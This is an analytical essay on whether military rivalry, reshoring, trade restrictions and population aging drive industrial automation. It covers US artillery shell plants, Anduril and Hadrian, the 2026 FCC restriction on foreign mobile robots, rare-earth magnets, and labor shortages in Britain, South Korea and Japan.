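Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the company plans to spend that sum from its own funds. General Dynamics is replacing most of Repkon's equipment with machines like those at Scranton, and plans to run two lines and make 20,000 shell bodies a month. It told investors it expects to start production in 2027. It has also hired Deterrence, a three-year-old company that promises to improve the plant with AI. Deterrence had never had a Pentagon contract either, so General Dynamics is again relying on a partner with little track record, though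 this time the machines are proven and General Dynamics is paying.

Mesquite is poor evidence that automation doesn't suit shell making, because Scranton also uses a robot to move hot steel and has delivered shells for years. Mesquite combined robots with an unfamiliar forming process, the wrong steel and a supplier that, former workers say, wouldn't share the passwords to its machines. The plant does show why closely linking automated steps is risky when the steps are new. If ten machines fail independently and any failure stops the line, the line runs only about 60% of the time when each machine works 95% of the time, and about 11% when each works 80% of the time. A plant with people and stacks of half-finished shells between the machines can keep some machines working while others are down.

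### The rest of the shortfall

The Army was producing 36,000 finished rounds a month in March 2026, so it would not have reached 100,000 a month even if the Mesquite plant had worked perfectly. The table uses the inspector general's figures for shell bodies, as Breaking Defense reports them.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Bodies a month in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
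| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Scranton fell short by 20,000 a month, two thirds of Mesquite's shortfall, because of trouble upgrading its equipment. The Army had announced a $243 million modernization there in 2023 (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Upgrading a working plant can therefore go badly too, although Scranton kept making shells in the meantime. The New York Times reported in May 2024 that Scranton and Wilkes-Barre together made about 36,000 shell bodies a month, the same as their combined figure almost two years later. If the two counts are comparable, most of the increase came early and output then stalled.

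The Army's head of acquisition, Brent Ingraham, told Congress in February 2026 that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). He may have been describing capacity rather than output. In July, an Army spokesperson confirmed the lower figure of 36,000 to CBS News (*Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts*).

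The inspector general forecasts output of 71,000 rounds a month without Mesquite, assuming that Scranton and Ingersoll both reach their targets. The Army plans to add the other 29,000 by December 2028, more than three years late, with 20,000 from the rebuilt Mesquite plant and 9,000 from other suppliers.

### Automated loading in Arkansas and Kansas

Automation has had a better start in loading. General Dynamics had never loaded this shell before, but it opened a plant in Camden, Arkansas, two years after starting construction in April 2023. An Army contracting officer who toured the plant said machines did everything "with very few operators" (Urbaniak, 2025, *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*). He had helped award the contract, so he isn't neutral, and he didn't say how many workers the plant had.

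Camden is designed to fill 50,000 shells a month. A smaller plant in Parsons, Kansas, run by Day & Zimmermann, opened in April 2026 with a planned capacity of 12,000. *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* (Chambers, 2026) credits the Parsons plant with "enhanced automation" but doesn't describe the machines. All the Army's plants together were finishing only 36,000 rounds a month in March, so Camden must have been running well below capacity.

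The inspector general attributes this mainly to a shortage of shell bodies. But the plants that make the bodies were producing about 10,000 more a month than the Army was turning into finished rounds, so the loading plants may also have had problems. The Army expects to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. If it has only 71,000 bodies a month to fill, about half of that expensive automated capacity will be idle.

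Camden also makes it less clear that haste was to blame at Mesquite. It has the same contractor and dates from the same emergency, but its machinery worked when it opened. Pouring explosive into finished shell bodies was also an established process, whereas nobody had used Repkon's equipment to make the M795.

In July 2026 the Army began building another loading complex in Iowa to replace a line from the Second World War. It awarded the $635 million contract without competition and before settling the terms, as it had for Mesquite. Chambers (2026), in *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*, says automation there will mainly make work with explosives safer, while also raising output. The Army would have had that reason to automate in peacetime too, and the old line was nearly worn out. The war probably brought the replacement forward by some years and made it bigger,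 which supports a modest version of the claim that rivalry drives automation.

### Hadrian and Anduril

Newer companies say they can automate weapons production better than established ones. Roughly 10,000 new firms entered the defense market in two years, according to *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, a July 2026 assessment by the Washington research center CSIS. Two of the best known, Hadrian and Anduril, approach automation differently.

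Hadrian makes precision metal parts for rockets, missiles and ships. Its software plans the work and writes much of the code for its machine tools, a job that otherwise takes experienced programmers and machinists. Hadrian still needs people to load and check the machines, and it claims it can train people with no factory background in about 30 days. If that is right, the company is mostly automating skill, as the managers who bought numerical control in the 1950s hoped to do. In July 2025 it announced $260 million in new financing and a factory in Mesa, Arizona, with about 350 jobs.

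Anduril makes weapons ranging from small drones to missiles and jet aircraft. In January 2025 it announced Arsenal-1, a factory of five million square feet near Columbus, Ohio. It said the factory would cost nearly $1 billion, employ 4,000 people and eventually make tens of thousands of weapons a year. A plant with that many workers would be far from fully automated. Anduril's main idea is to design weapons that ordinary workers can assemble from commercial parts, which makes a factory less dependent on specialized machines and workers.

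These are the companies' own plans and claims. Floor space, financing and jobs don't measure how many parts customers have accepted or how much labor each one required. The Mesquite factory also had an impressive opening, but three former workers told ProPublica that the shells on display that day came from elsewhere.

### More workers in Ukraine and Russia

Russia and Ukraine have raised output largely by adding workers. Ukrainian officials say the country made more than two million drones in 2024, compared with a few thousand a year before the invasion. Most were small quadcopters. Workers solder the electronics, screw the motors to a frame and test the drones by hand, often in small workshops with parts from China. Some volunteers assemble drones at home.

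Hand assembly suits the war because Russian jamming forces Ukrainian designers to change radios and software every few weeks. A worker can learn a new layout in an afternoon, while an automated line might need new fixtures and programs. A large automated factory would also be an obvious target for Russian missiles. People still assemble most of the robots that Ukraine uses to deliver supplies at the front.

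Russia had old Soviet plants with room for more workers. In March 2024 CNN reported a NATO estimate that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, with factories running day and night in 12-hour shifts. A few weeks earlier, President Putin had said the arms industry had created 520,000 jobs in a year and a half. The workers at a drone factory in Tatarstan included teenage students. Russia also bought many more numerically controlled machine tools from China, so labor doesn't explain all of the increase in output.

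The NATO estimate is about seven times what the US Army was producing two years later. It covers several sizes of shell and may include old ones that Russia had refurbished, so the real gap is probably smaller. But the comparison suggests that spare factories and people to staff them can raise output sooner than new automated plants. The United States had given up most of its spare shell capacity. It had kept some in government-owned plants because, as GAO's *Army Ammunition* (2022) explains, private industry was unwilling to maintain it.

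Factories can't keep adding shifts when a country runs short of workers, and the US Navy's shipyards already have trouble hiring. A labor shortage makes machines more attractive, though they take longer to arrive than new employees.

### Explosives, rocket motors and approval

A faster machine does little to raise output if another part of the weapon is missing. The United States closed its last factory for TNT, the main explosive in these shells, in 1986 and came to rely on imports. The Army has now awarded a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant, again without competitive bidding, to a company that split off from Repkon and says it is entirely separate from it.

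France has a similar problem with steel. In November 2026 it ordered an expansion, including new machining units, that should raise production from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029. But the only French company able to make the hollow shell bodies had gone into receivership less than three weeks earlier, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). Guns also wear out, and Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that a single aging arsenal in New York makes all the Army's large barrels and couldn't keep up with Ukraine's need for more than 30 a month.

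The solid rocket motor is often the scarce part in missile production. For years, two companies made most American motors. A manufacturer mixes the propellant, pours it into a case and lets it cure for days. Robots can't speed up the curing, although more molds and ovens allow more motors to cure at once. Anduril is building a motor plant in Mississippi, partly with Defense Production Act money, and has said that automation and a new mixing method will let it make 6,000 motors a year.

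Military approval also slows changes to a production line. Before accepting shells from a new line, the Army runs a first article test on early samples to check that they meet its specifications. An arms maker that installs a better machine may have to have its shells tested again, whereas a car company can change a part once its own engineers are satisfied. The tests protect gun crews, who can be killed if a shell bursts in the barrel, but they also give manufacturers a reason to keep an old, approved process.

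### Why small and irregular orders discourage automation

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an automated line costs $4 million and saves $5 of labor on every shell, and the company wants its money back within two years. At 36,000 shells a month, the line saves about $2.2 million a year and pays for itself in 1.9 years, so the company buys it. At the prewar rate of 14,000, the line would take 4.8 years to pay for itself. If the army orders 36,000 a month for one year and then returns to 14,000, it would take 3.2 years. A company that expects the war to end will hire people or run a second shift instead, because it can lay off workers when the orders stop.

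Small batches make this worse, since every change of product takes time. Scranton cut the labor needed to switch one forging press between products from 18–24 hours to 2–4 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Scranton AAP Manufactures Projectiles to Enhance Munitions Readiness*. On an order of 100 shells, the old changeover added at least 11 minutes of labor per shell, and the new one adds about two at most. On an order of 10,000, both add a negligible amount. Equipment that switches products quickly is one way to make automation worthwhile for irregular orders. The Army wants the Iowa complex to run economically at both wartime and minimum rates.

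American munitions orders have been very irregular. Mark Cancian, a defense analyst, told Federal News Network (2026) that after the Cold War the Pentagon expected short regional wars, so it bought few munitions and let companies size their factories for peacetime. Air Force spending on missiles rose from $2.2 billion in 2021 to $6 billion in 2024, fell to $3.7 billion in 2026 and is due to reach $11.4 billion in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* notes that the Pentagon asked for 341 of its newest Patriot interceptors in one year and 3,203 in the next.

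Demand can also shift to other weapons. Drones have taken over some of the work of artillery in Ukraine, and the war with Iran turned the US government's attention to missiles and interceptors. A company that began automating shell production in 2023 might have finished its line just as demand for shells fell.

*Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that congressional auditors found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need. Without one, a manufacturer has to guess how long orders will last, and if they end early, it loses less money by having added a second shift than by having bought new machines. A government could fix much of this by promising to buy a minimum number of munitions for ten years, or by paying for idle machines directly.

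## Reshoring and trade restrictions on robots

A government that fears losing foreign supplies can push companies to bring factories home, which is called reshoring. If wages are higher at home, the factories have more reason to automate, because replacing a worker with a machine saves more money.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot cell costs $180,000 and does the work of two people. In a country where a worker costs $6,000 a year, the cell takes 15 years to pay for itself, so a company there keeps its workers. In Ohio, where a worker costs $60,000 a year, it takes 18 months. A 25% tariff on the cell raises that to 22.5 months, so a company that moves production to Ohio and wants its money back within two years would still buy it.

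But the tariff also applies to factories already in Ohio. If one of them is considering a machine with a payback period of 1.8 years, the tariff raises that to 2.25 years, and the factory keeps its workers instead of buying the machine. Rivalry can therefore encourage automation in factories that move while discouraging it in the much larger number that stay.

### Do factories that come home use more robots?

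Economists have mostly studied whether robots cause reshoring, rather than whether reshoring leads firms to use more robots. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers increases reshoring activity by 2.5%. An industry might buy robots because it is already expanding at home, so the three economists predict its robot use from robot use in similar countries. They also find that tariffs increase reshoring.

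*Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (World Economic Forum, 2019) describes a model in which companies either hire workers abroad or use robots at home. Because the model assumes that reshored production is automated, it can't test whether it is. The data on jobs are more informative. Reshoring is associated with higher wages and more employment for high-skilled workers, but not for low-skilled ones. That is what one would expect if machines did the simpler work, though the returning industries may also just need more engineers.

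Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) found that American robots reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to competition from them. This is also evidence that robots affect where companies produce, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a government moves production for security reasons.

Chip plants are the best-known examples of reshoring for security, but they are a poor test of the wage effect because they are highly automated everywhere. In both Taiwan and Arizona, overhead carriers move wafers between machines. A fair comparison would need the number of workers per wafer at two plants making the same kind of chip, and companies rarely publish that figure.

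New plants can also need extra workers at first to install equipment. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant because it couldn't find enough skilled workers for this, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. In September 2025 immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many were there to set up the machines.

### The July 2026 restriction on mobile robots

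While trying to bring factories home, the United States has made some robots harder to import. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models of listed devices can't get it.

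According to the FCC (2026) notice, a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC a formal finding the day before, and the law required it to act. The agencies warned that foreign robots could collect data for spies, that someone could take control of them remotely, and that relying on foreign suppliers was itself a risk. The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that the agencies cited a case in which someone had gained remote access to thousands of foreign robots in American homes.

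According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, the full definition covers robots that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), operate at a distance from a human supervisor, and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation. This includes humanoids, four-legged robots and the mobile robots that carry goods in warehouses, as well as many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The definition excludes drones, cars and medical devices. It also excludes fixed robot arms, which make up most of the industrial robots that IFR counts.

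The rule bans new models from every foreign country, although Reuters described it as a ban on new Chinese models. It can also apply to American companies, because a robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A humanoid assembled in Texas from mostly Asian parts would therefore count as foreign.

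The restriction has large exemptions. An FCC (2026) fact sheet explains that companies can keep importing and selling models that were already authorized, and owners can keep using robots they have bought. The rule doesn't affect federal government purchases. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) adds that a waiver allows certain software updates until at least January 2029.

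A foreign manufacturer can also ask the Department of War (the Pentagon) for a Conditional Approval, but it must disclose its owners and suppliers and submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the first two went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Neither approval expires as long as the company keeps to its plan and passes further checks. The restriction therefore also encourages foreign robot makers to build factories in America.

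Restrictions on robots, though meant to secure American supplies, may still cause trouble for factories that the government wants. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* reports that the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain driverless carts in its American chip plants. Without such waivers, the restrictions could hold up chip production.

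### The $4,600 robot and the $278,000 robot

Critics of the restriction say that American researchers depend on cheap Chinese robots. NDTV Profit, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that a four-legged Unitree robot costs roughly $4,600, while a comparable American one, from a company such as Boston Dynamics, costs nearly $278,000, or about 60 times as much.

The two are probably not comparable, although the article doesn't name the models. Unitree's cheapest robot dogs are light machines for hobbyists and researchers, while Boston Dynamics sells its larger robot dog, Spot, mainly for industrial inspection. Spot cost $74,500 when it went on general sale in 2020, so the $278,000 presumably includes extras such as an arm, sensors or a service contract.

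The robot dogs that DEEP Robotics sells for inspecting Chinese power grids are a better match. They cost roughly $130,000 to $150,000 each, about half as much as the American robot.

A university laboratory, though, may need only the cheap robot. A student testing walking software needs a robot with legs, but it doesn't have to survive years in a power station. The laboratory can still buy any Unitree model that the FCC authorized before the restriction, so the restriction should harm research only slightly at first, and more as those models become outdated.

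### Tariffs and the Commerce Department's inquiry

Fixed robots are subject to tariffs but not to the FCC restriction. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* sets out the rates that President Trump imposed in April 2026. The rate is 50% for products made of those metals, 25% for other goods consisting mostly of them, and a temporarily reduced 15% for fixed industrial machinery. Since the arm may be only a third of a project's cost, a 15% tariff on it adds about 5% to the total. That would matter only to companies already close to their payback limit.

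These rates could hurt American robot makers, who might pay 25% or 50% on an imported metal part while a customer pays 15% on a finished foreign machine. The Commerce Department has since given relief for some industrial robots and components, according to Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026).

Larger tariffs may follow from an inquiry the Commerce Department opened in September 2025 into imports of robots and industrial machinery. The inquiry falls under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* lists machine tools, presses, industrial ovens and laser cutters among the products covered.

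On 28 October 2026 Trump accepted the department's finding that these imports threaten national security, but he imposed no new tariffs. He ordered talks with trading partners and wants a report within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027. He could then choose tariffs, quotas, or a program to encourage investment in American production.

The department's findings, summarized in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), help explain his caution. The United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery and makes less than it uses. Domestic producers made equipment worth about $86 billion in 2024, while robots and industrial machinery supported about $7.1 trillion in shipments of manufactured goods. A tariff that helped the equipment makers would raise costs for manufacturers whose shipments are worth roughly 80 times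 as much, including the companies that build missiles and ships.

### Magnets from China

China can make robots scarce as well as expensive because it produces around nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. The compact electric motors in a robot's joints usually contain strong magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Manufacturers often add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when the motor gets hot.

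In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth metals, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports fell sharply over the next two months. Elon Musk said in April that the controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. China announced wider controls in October 2025 but suspended them for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, leaving the April rules in force.

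A tariff on magnets would hardly change the price of a robot, since magnets account for only a small part of its cost. A missing export license is much worse, because the manufacturer can't finish the motor without the magnets. Chinese robot makers don't need an export license to buy magnets at home, so China's export controls can slow automation abroad without slowing it in China.

The American government has responded by paying for a domestic supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory. This is a direct security premium, but most of it pays for replacing a supplier rather than for additional robots.

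### The argument over a national strategy

The American robot industry wants a national plan like China's. Its trade association, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), has presented lawmakers with a "Vision for a National Robotics Strategy", whose proposals include a federal robotics office, tax incentives, and money for training and research.

Robot companies disagree about trade restrictions. Semafor reports that some want tariffs only on finished robots, presumably because they buy foreign parts themselves. Evan Beard, who runs the robot-arm maker Standard Bots, wants either a ban on Chinese robots or tariffs that match Chinese subsidies throughout the supply chain. He said he didn't think his company had ever competed against a Chinese robot, but he and others argue for acting before Chinese companies arrive. They cite drones, where the Chinese company DJI took nearly 80% of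 the American market.

Very little happened on robot trade restrictions for part of 2026. One executive told Semafor that the administration had paused "all anti-China-related policy steps" until Trump met Xi in Beijing, and then the Iran war delayed the summit. This account comes from one anonymous source with an interest in the outcome, but the Commerce Department's inquiry was also slow. Its 270-day deadline fell at the end of May. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) dates the department's report to the 90 days before 28 October, so the report was at least about two months late.

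There were also practical obstacles. According to the same executive, nobody in the administration was in charge of robotics, and humanoids had no import code of their own, so customs officers couldn't easily have charged a special tariff on them. The FCC restriction avoided the import code problem because it works through equipment authorization. Because it covers all foreign countries, it may also have provoked Beijing less than a rule aimed at China would have, though Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids.

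As of November 2026, the United States still has separate measures but no overall strategy. The Pentagon lends money to companies that make robots and industrial machinery, and another federal program advises small manufacturers on adopting new technology. Members of both parties have introduced a bill to create a National Robotics Commission, and several other bills would limit Chinese influence in the industry.

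### Would protection build an industry?

The best argument for protection is that robot makers learn by producing. Suppose a robot's cost falls by 20% every time total production doubles, as the cost of solar panels did, and an American humanoid costs twice as much as a Chinese one. The American company would have to increase its total production about eightfold, or three doublings, to reach today's Chinese cost. It might never sell that many robots if customers could buy the cheaper Chinese one, but a protected market would give it a chance.

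But Chinese companies are learning too, and from a much larger base. By the time the American company matched today's Chinese cost, the Chinese cost would probably have fallen. Protection might then have to continue indefinitely, and American warehouses would keep paying more for robots than their foreign competitors.

Trade protection makes more sense for humanoids than for robot arms. Few factories depend on humanoids yet, so raising their price does little immediate harm, and several American companies already build them. American factories need arms now, and most of the arms they buy are foreign. Daniel Diez of the humanoid maker Agility told Semafor that tariffs stop working once there are no domestic alternatives. He was arguing for quick action on Chinese robots, but the United States may have lost its domestic alternatives for many kinds of industrial robot long ago.

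China built its own robot industry mainly through subsidies and did not shut out foreign robot arms, so taxpayers bore most of the cost and factories had less reason to postpone automation. Domestic companies now supply 57% of China's robot market, according to an IFR release in The Gilmer Mirror.

None of this answers the security argument. If a rival could switch off the robots in American warehouses during a war, having fewer might be safer. A government could reasonably accept slower automation for that reason, and rivalry would then be holding automation back.

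### American robot purchases so far

American robot installations rose by 12% in 2025, while those in Japan, Germany and South Korea fell. *Robotics Advances, Leaders Take Center Stage* reports that installations also fell by 7% in Mexico, their third straight yearly decline. A shift of production to the United States could explain this pattern.

The industries that bought more robots don't fit the reshoring explanation very well. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) credits the recovery to the food industry and sectors outside manufacturing, while car makers and their suppliers bought about 1% fewer robots. Reshoring for security would be more likely to show up in chips, medicines or metals. The United States had also installed more robots in two earlier years. Even if reshoring caused the entire increase of about 4,100 robots, that would be less than 1% of the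 robots installed worldwide in 2025.

Orders in 2026 fit better. In the first half of the year, American and Canadian companies ordered only 2% more robots than a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *North American Robot Demand Growing*. In the third quarter they ordered 24.8% more. The changes below are from A3, as reported in American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands*.

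| Buyers | Robots ordered, third quarter of 2026 against a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Chips, electronics and optics | +97.6% |
| Car parts | +90.4% |
| Plastics and rubber | +67.7% |
| Medicines and life sciences | +38.7% |
| Metals | +37.0% |
| Car makers | +7.5% |
| Food and consumer goods | −23.7% |
| All buyers | +24.8% |

The government wants chips, medicines and metals produced at home. But demand for AI chips would lead companies to expand electronics production even without great-power rivalry, and A3 attributes the strong quarter to a general recovery in manufacturing. Some buyers may also have ordered early to avoid tariffs the Commerce Department was considering. If so, orders should weaken later, although the threat of tariffs will last at least until the talks end in 2027.

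Tariffs don't seem to have raised robot prices much. The average order value per robot was about 16% higher than a year earlier in the second quarter, but only 1% higher in the third. PYMNTS's *Robot Orders Surge to $622 Million as Earnings Follow* takes the second-quarter rise as a sign that companies were choosing more capable machines. A lasting tariff effect would have appeared in both quarters, so the mix of robots companies bought more likely caused the jump.

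Trade restrictions haven't visibly reduced American purchases of industrial robots, and reshoring may have increased them slightly. These figures are of little use for judging the FCC restriction, because it exempts fixed arms and was only two months old when the third quarter ended. Its effects should appear first in warehouses, once the mobile robots authorized before July 2026 need replacing.

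## Population decline and shortages of soldiers and workers

A country with fewer young people has a reason to buy robots whether or not it has a rival. Workers for manual jobs become scarce, their wages rise, and machines pay for themselves sooner. Rivalry can make the shortage worse, because a growing army takes some of the same people out of factories and farms. The effects of aging and rivalry are easy to confuse today because China, Japan and South Korea are all aging while preparing for a possible war.

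### Aging and robots in 60 countries

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) estimated the effect of aging on the use of industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. It measured aging as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. It included aging forecast up to 2025, because a company buying a robot has to consider whom it could hire later in the machine's life.

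An increase of ten percentage points in that ratio was associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, and the average country added about three over the same period. The ratio rose by roughly 20 points more in Germany than in the United States, which accounts for about half of the difference in the number of robots they added. Giving more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors raises that share to about 80%.

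Aging alone explains about 35% of the variation between countries. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of "close to a half", but the calculation that reaches 48% also includes differences between world regions.

Automation could also affect a country's age structure, by attracting young immigrants or driving them away. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, long before companies were deciding whether to buy robots. The estimated effect of aging on robot adoption became slightly larger. Aging countries also imported more of other automatic machines, such as numerically controlled tools, but not more computers or manual tools. This suggests companies were replacing scarce production workers rather than just buying more equipment of every kind.

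A falling population doesn't seem to increase robot adoption by itself. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for the age mix, changes in population had no relationship with it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) cites their work for the observation that countries with the most old people relative to workers have the most robots. But the share of people over 65 had no relationship with adoption either once the age mix of the workforce was included. The relevant shortage is of people young enough for manual factory work.

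The study has no measure of military rivalry, so it can't directly compare the two causes. But rivalry is unlikely to explain Germany's adoption of robots, because Germany cut defense spending from about 2.5% of GDP in 1990 to 1.2% in 2014 while it kept buying them. South Korea is harder to interpret, because it faces a hostile neighbor, aged the fastest and added the most robots. The overall result holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo check whether South Korea accounts for it, though some estimates are smaller.

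### When the Royal Navy took the farmhands

Britain's army and navy took a large share of its workers during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815. Broadstreet's *Where have all the workers gone?* calculates that in 1809 the number of men in the army, militia and navy equalled nearly 15% of the prime-age male population of England and Wales.

Farmers felt the loss of workers most in winter, when threshing (beating the grain off the stalks) took about half of their labor. Threshing machines already existed, and a witness from one parish later told a government commission that a machine did in two months the work that had taken the men ten months.

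In *Fighting for Growth*, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022) tested whether recruitment led farmers to buy such machines. They used military records to trace the home parishes of soldiers and sailors, and found 4,875 farm machines, mostly in newspaper advertisements for farms. They separated machines that replaced manual work, such as threshers and horse rakes, from those that did work nobody had done before, such as turnip cutters.

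The navy preferred to recruit in trading towns, where there was little farming, so comparing places by how many men it took would be misleading. Voth and colleagues instead used how close each place was to deep water. Large warships anchored in about 15 meters of water and sent small boats ashore to find men, often by force. Among places near the coast, the navy therefore took more men where deep water was close to land. That depth didn't matter to the army, or to merchant ships, which were smaller.

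Two districts in Norfolk, Smithdon and Clackclose, illustrate the method. Both had fertile land and similar shares of people working in farming, but Smithdon was 2.4 kilometers from deep water and Clackclose was 39. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and Smithdon ended up with 14 labor-saving machines while Clackclose had seven.

Across all coastal places, an increase of one standard deviation in naval recruitment raised the number of labor-saving machines by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on other machines. This is good evidence that a shortage of men led farmers to mechanize, but the size of the effect is less certain. The simple correlation between recruitment and labor-saving machines is only 0.2 standard deviations or less. Voth and colleagues attribute most of the gap to incomplete records, since they could match only about a third of the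 sailors to a parish. That is plausible, though it means the large estimate depends heavily on whether sea depth is a fair test. In the abstract of a 2026 edition, Voth and colleagues say more cautiously that the evidence "suggests" the link is causal.

The machines stayed in use after the men came home, partly because they had improved in the meantime. The effect was stronger in places that had trained more mechanics, which fits Müller's view that a shortage of people who can install robots limits automation today.

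No great power is now taking workers into its armed forces on this scale. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty and would need more than 10 million to match the British share. China has about 2 million, equal to roughly 0.3% of its employed population. Without a major war, military recruitment is too small to cause a general shortage of factory workers in either country.

### Shortages without a machine to buy

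Farmers in 1809 could buy a threshing machine. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, studied a labor shortage that affected some crops that had suitable machines and others that did not.

At the end of 1964 the United States ended the bracero program, which had brought in almost half a million Mexican farm workers a year. The government hoped that farmers would hire more Americans and pay them better. Clemens and colleagues compared states that had relied on the program with states that hadn't. If farmers had kept the same methods and equipment, wages should have risen by about 12% in a typical state that relied heavily on braceros. The researchers found no such rise, and no increase in jobs for American farm workers.

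Tomato growers in California switched to harvesting machines almost immediately. The machines had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers had bought them while labor was plentiful. Growers in Ohio, which the change didn't affect, didn't switch. Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine, and farmers in the affected states mostly grew less of them.

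A labor shortage can therefore speed up adoption of a machine that already works, but it may reduce output where no such machine exists. Much of the scattered repair work that Lee describes is closer to picking strawberries, which had no working machine, than to harvesting tomatoes. A country that lost these repair workers might have more power cuts for years before robots could do the work.

### South Korea's shrinking army

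South Korea drafts nearly all able-bodied young men. According to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry seeks to fill 60% of ranks with career soldiers*, the number eligible fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and the defense ministry expects it to fall to 120,000 in 2043. The 2043 figure is unlikely to be far off, because the men who will be 20 that year have already been born. The Korea Times' *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026) reports that the armed forces had shrunk to about 450,000 people by 2025, eight years earlier than a Korean defense institute had forecast.

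South Korea's defense ministry wants about 30 times its present drone capability by 2040, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The target is hard to judge because, as Song (2026) notes in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, the ministry hasn't published how many drones it has now or how many it wants. About 22,000 soldiers guard the front line with North Korea. By around 2040, the defense minister wants AI to watch for intruders there and about 6,000 soldiers to respond.

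Decisions about length of service would affect troop numbers more than the border plan. With 120,000 men a year, each month of service adds at most 10,000 conscripts to the army. Most of them now serve 18 months. President Lee Jae Myung wants to offer a choice between 10 months as a conscript and 36 months as a better-paid noncommissioned officer. If everyone chose 10 months, the army would lose up to 80,000 conscripts, five times as many soldiers as the border plan would save. The ministry is reluctant to shorten service and would rather recruit more career soldiers, but a defense expert quoted in The Korea Times says few people apply for the junior posts even now.

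So far, most of this automation is military rather than industrial. The army has commissioned a study of maintenance robots, automated warehouses and driverless transport, according to Anadolu Agency's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor*. *South Korean president calls for 'smart' military amid low birth rate* (Gökce, 2026) reports that the navy tested a humanoid robot at a ship's helm in July 2026. Civilian companies could use much of the same warehouse and repair equipment, so industry may also benefit if the army buys it. Song also points out that uncrewed equipment still needs people to operate and repair it.

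### Japan's empty posts

Japan has no draft, so its military has to compete with employers, and it is losing potential recruits to them. This is the reverse of Napoleonic Britain, where the navy took workers from the farms. In the 2023 fiscal year the Japanese military recruited 9,959 people, 51% of its target of 19,598, according to Miele (2026), in *Il "nuovo" Giappone ha grandi ambizioni militari. Ma mancano i soldati*. The number of Japanese aged 18 to 26 has fallen by about 40% since the mid-1990s, and there were 3.52 job openings for every new school graduate looking for work.

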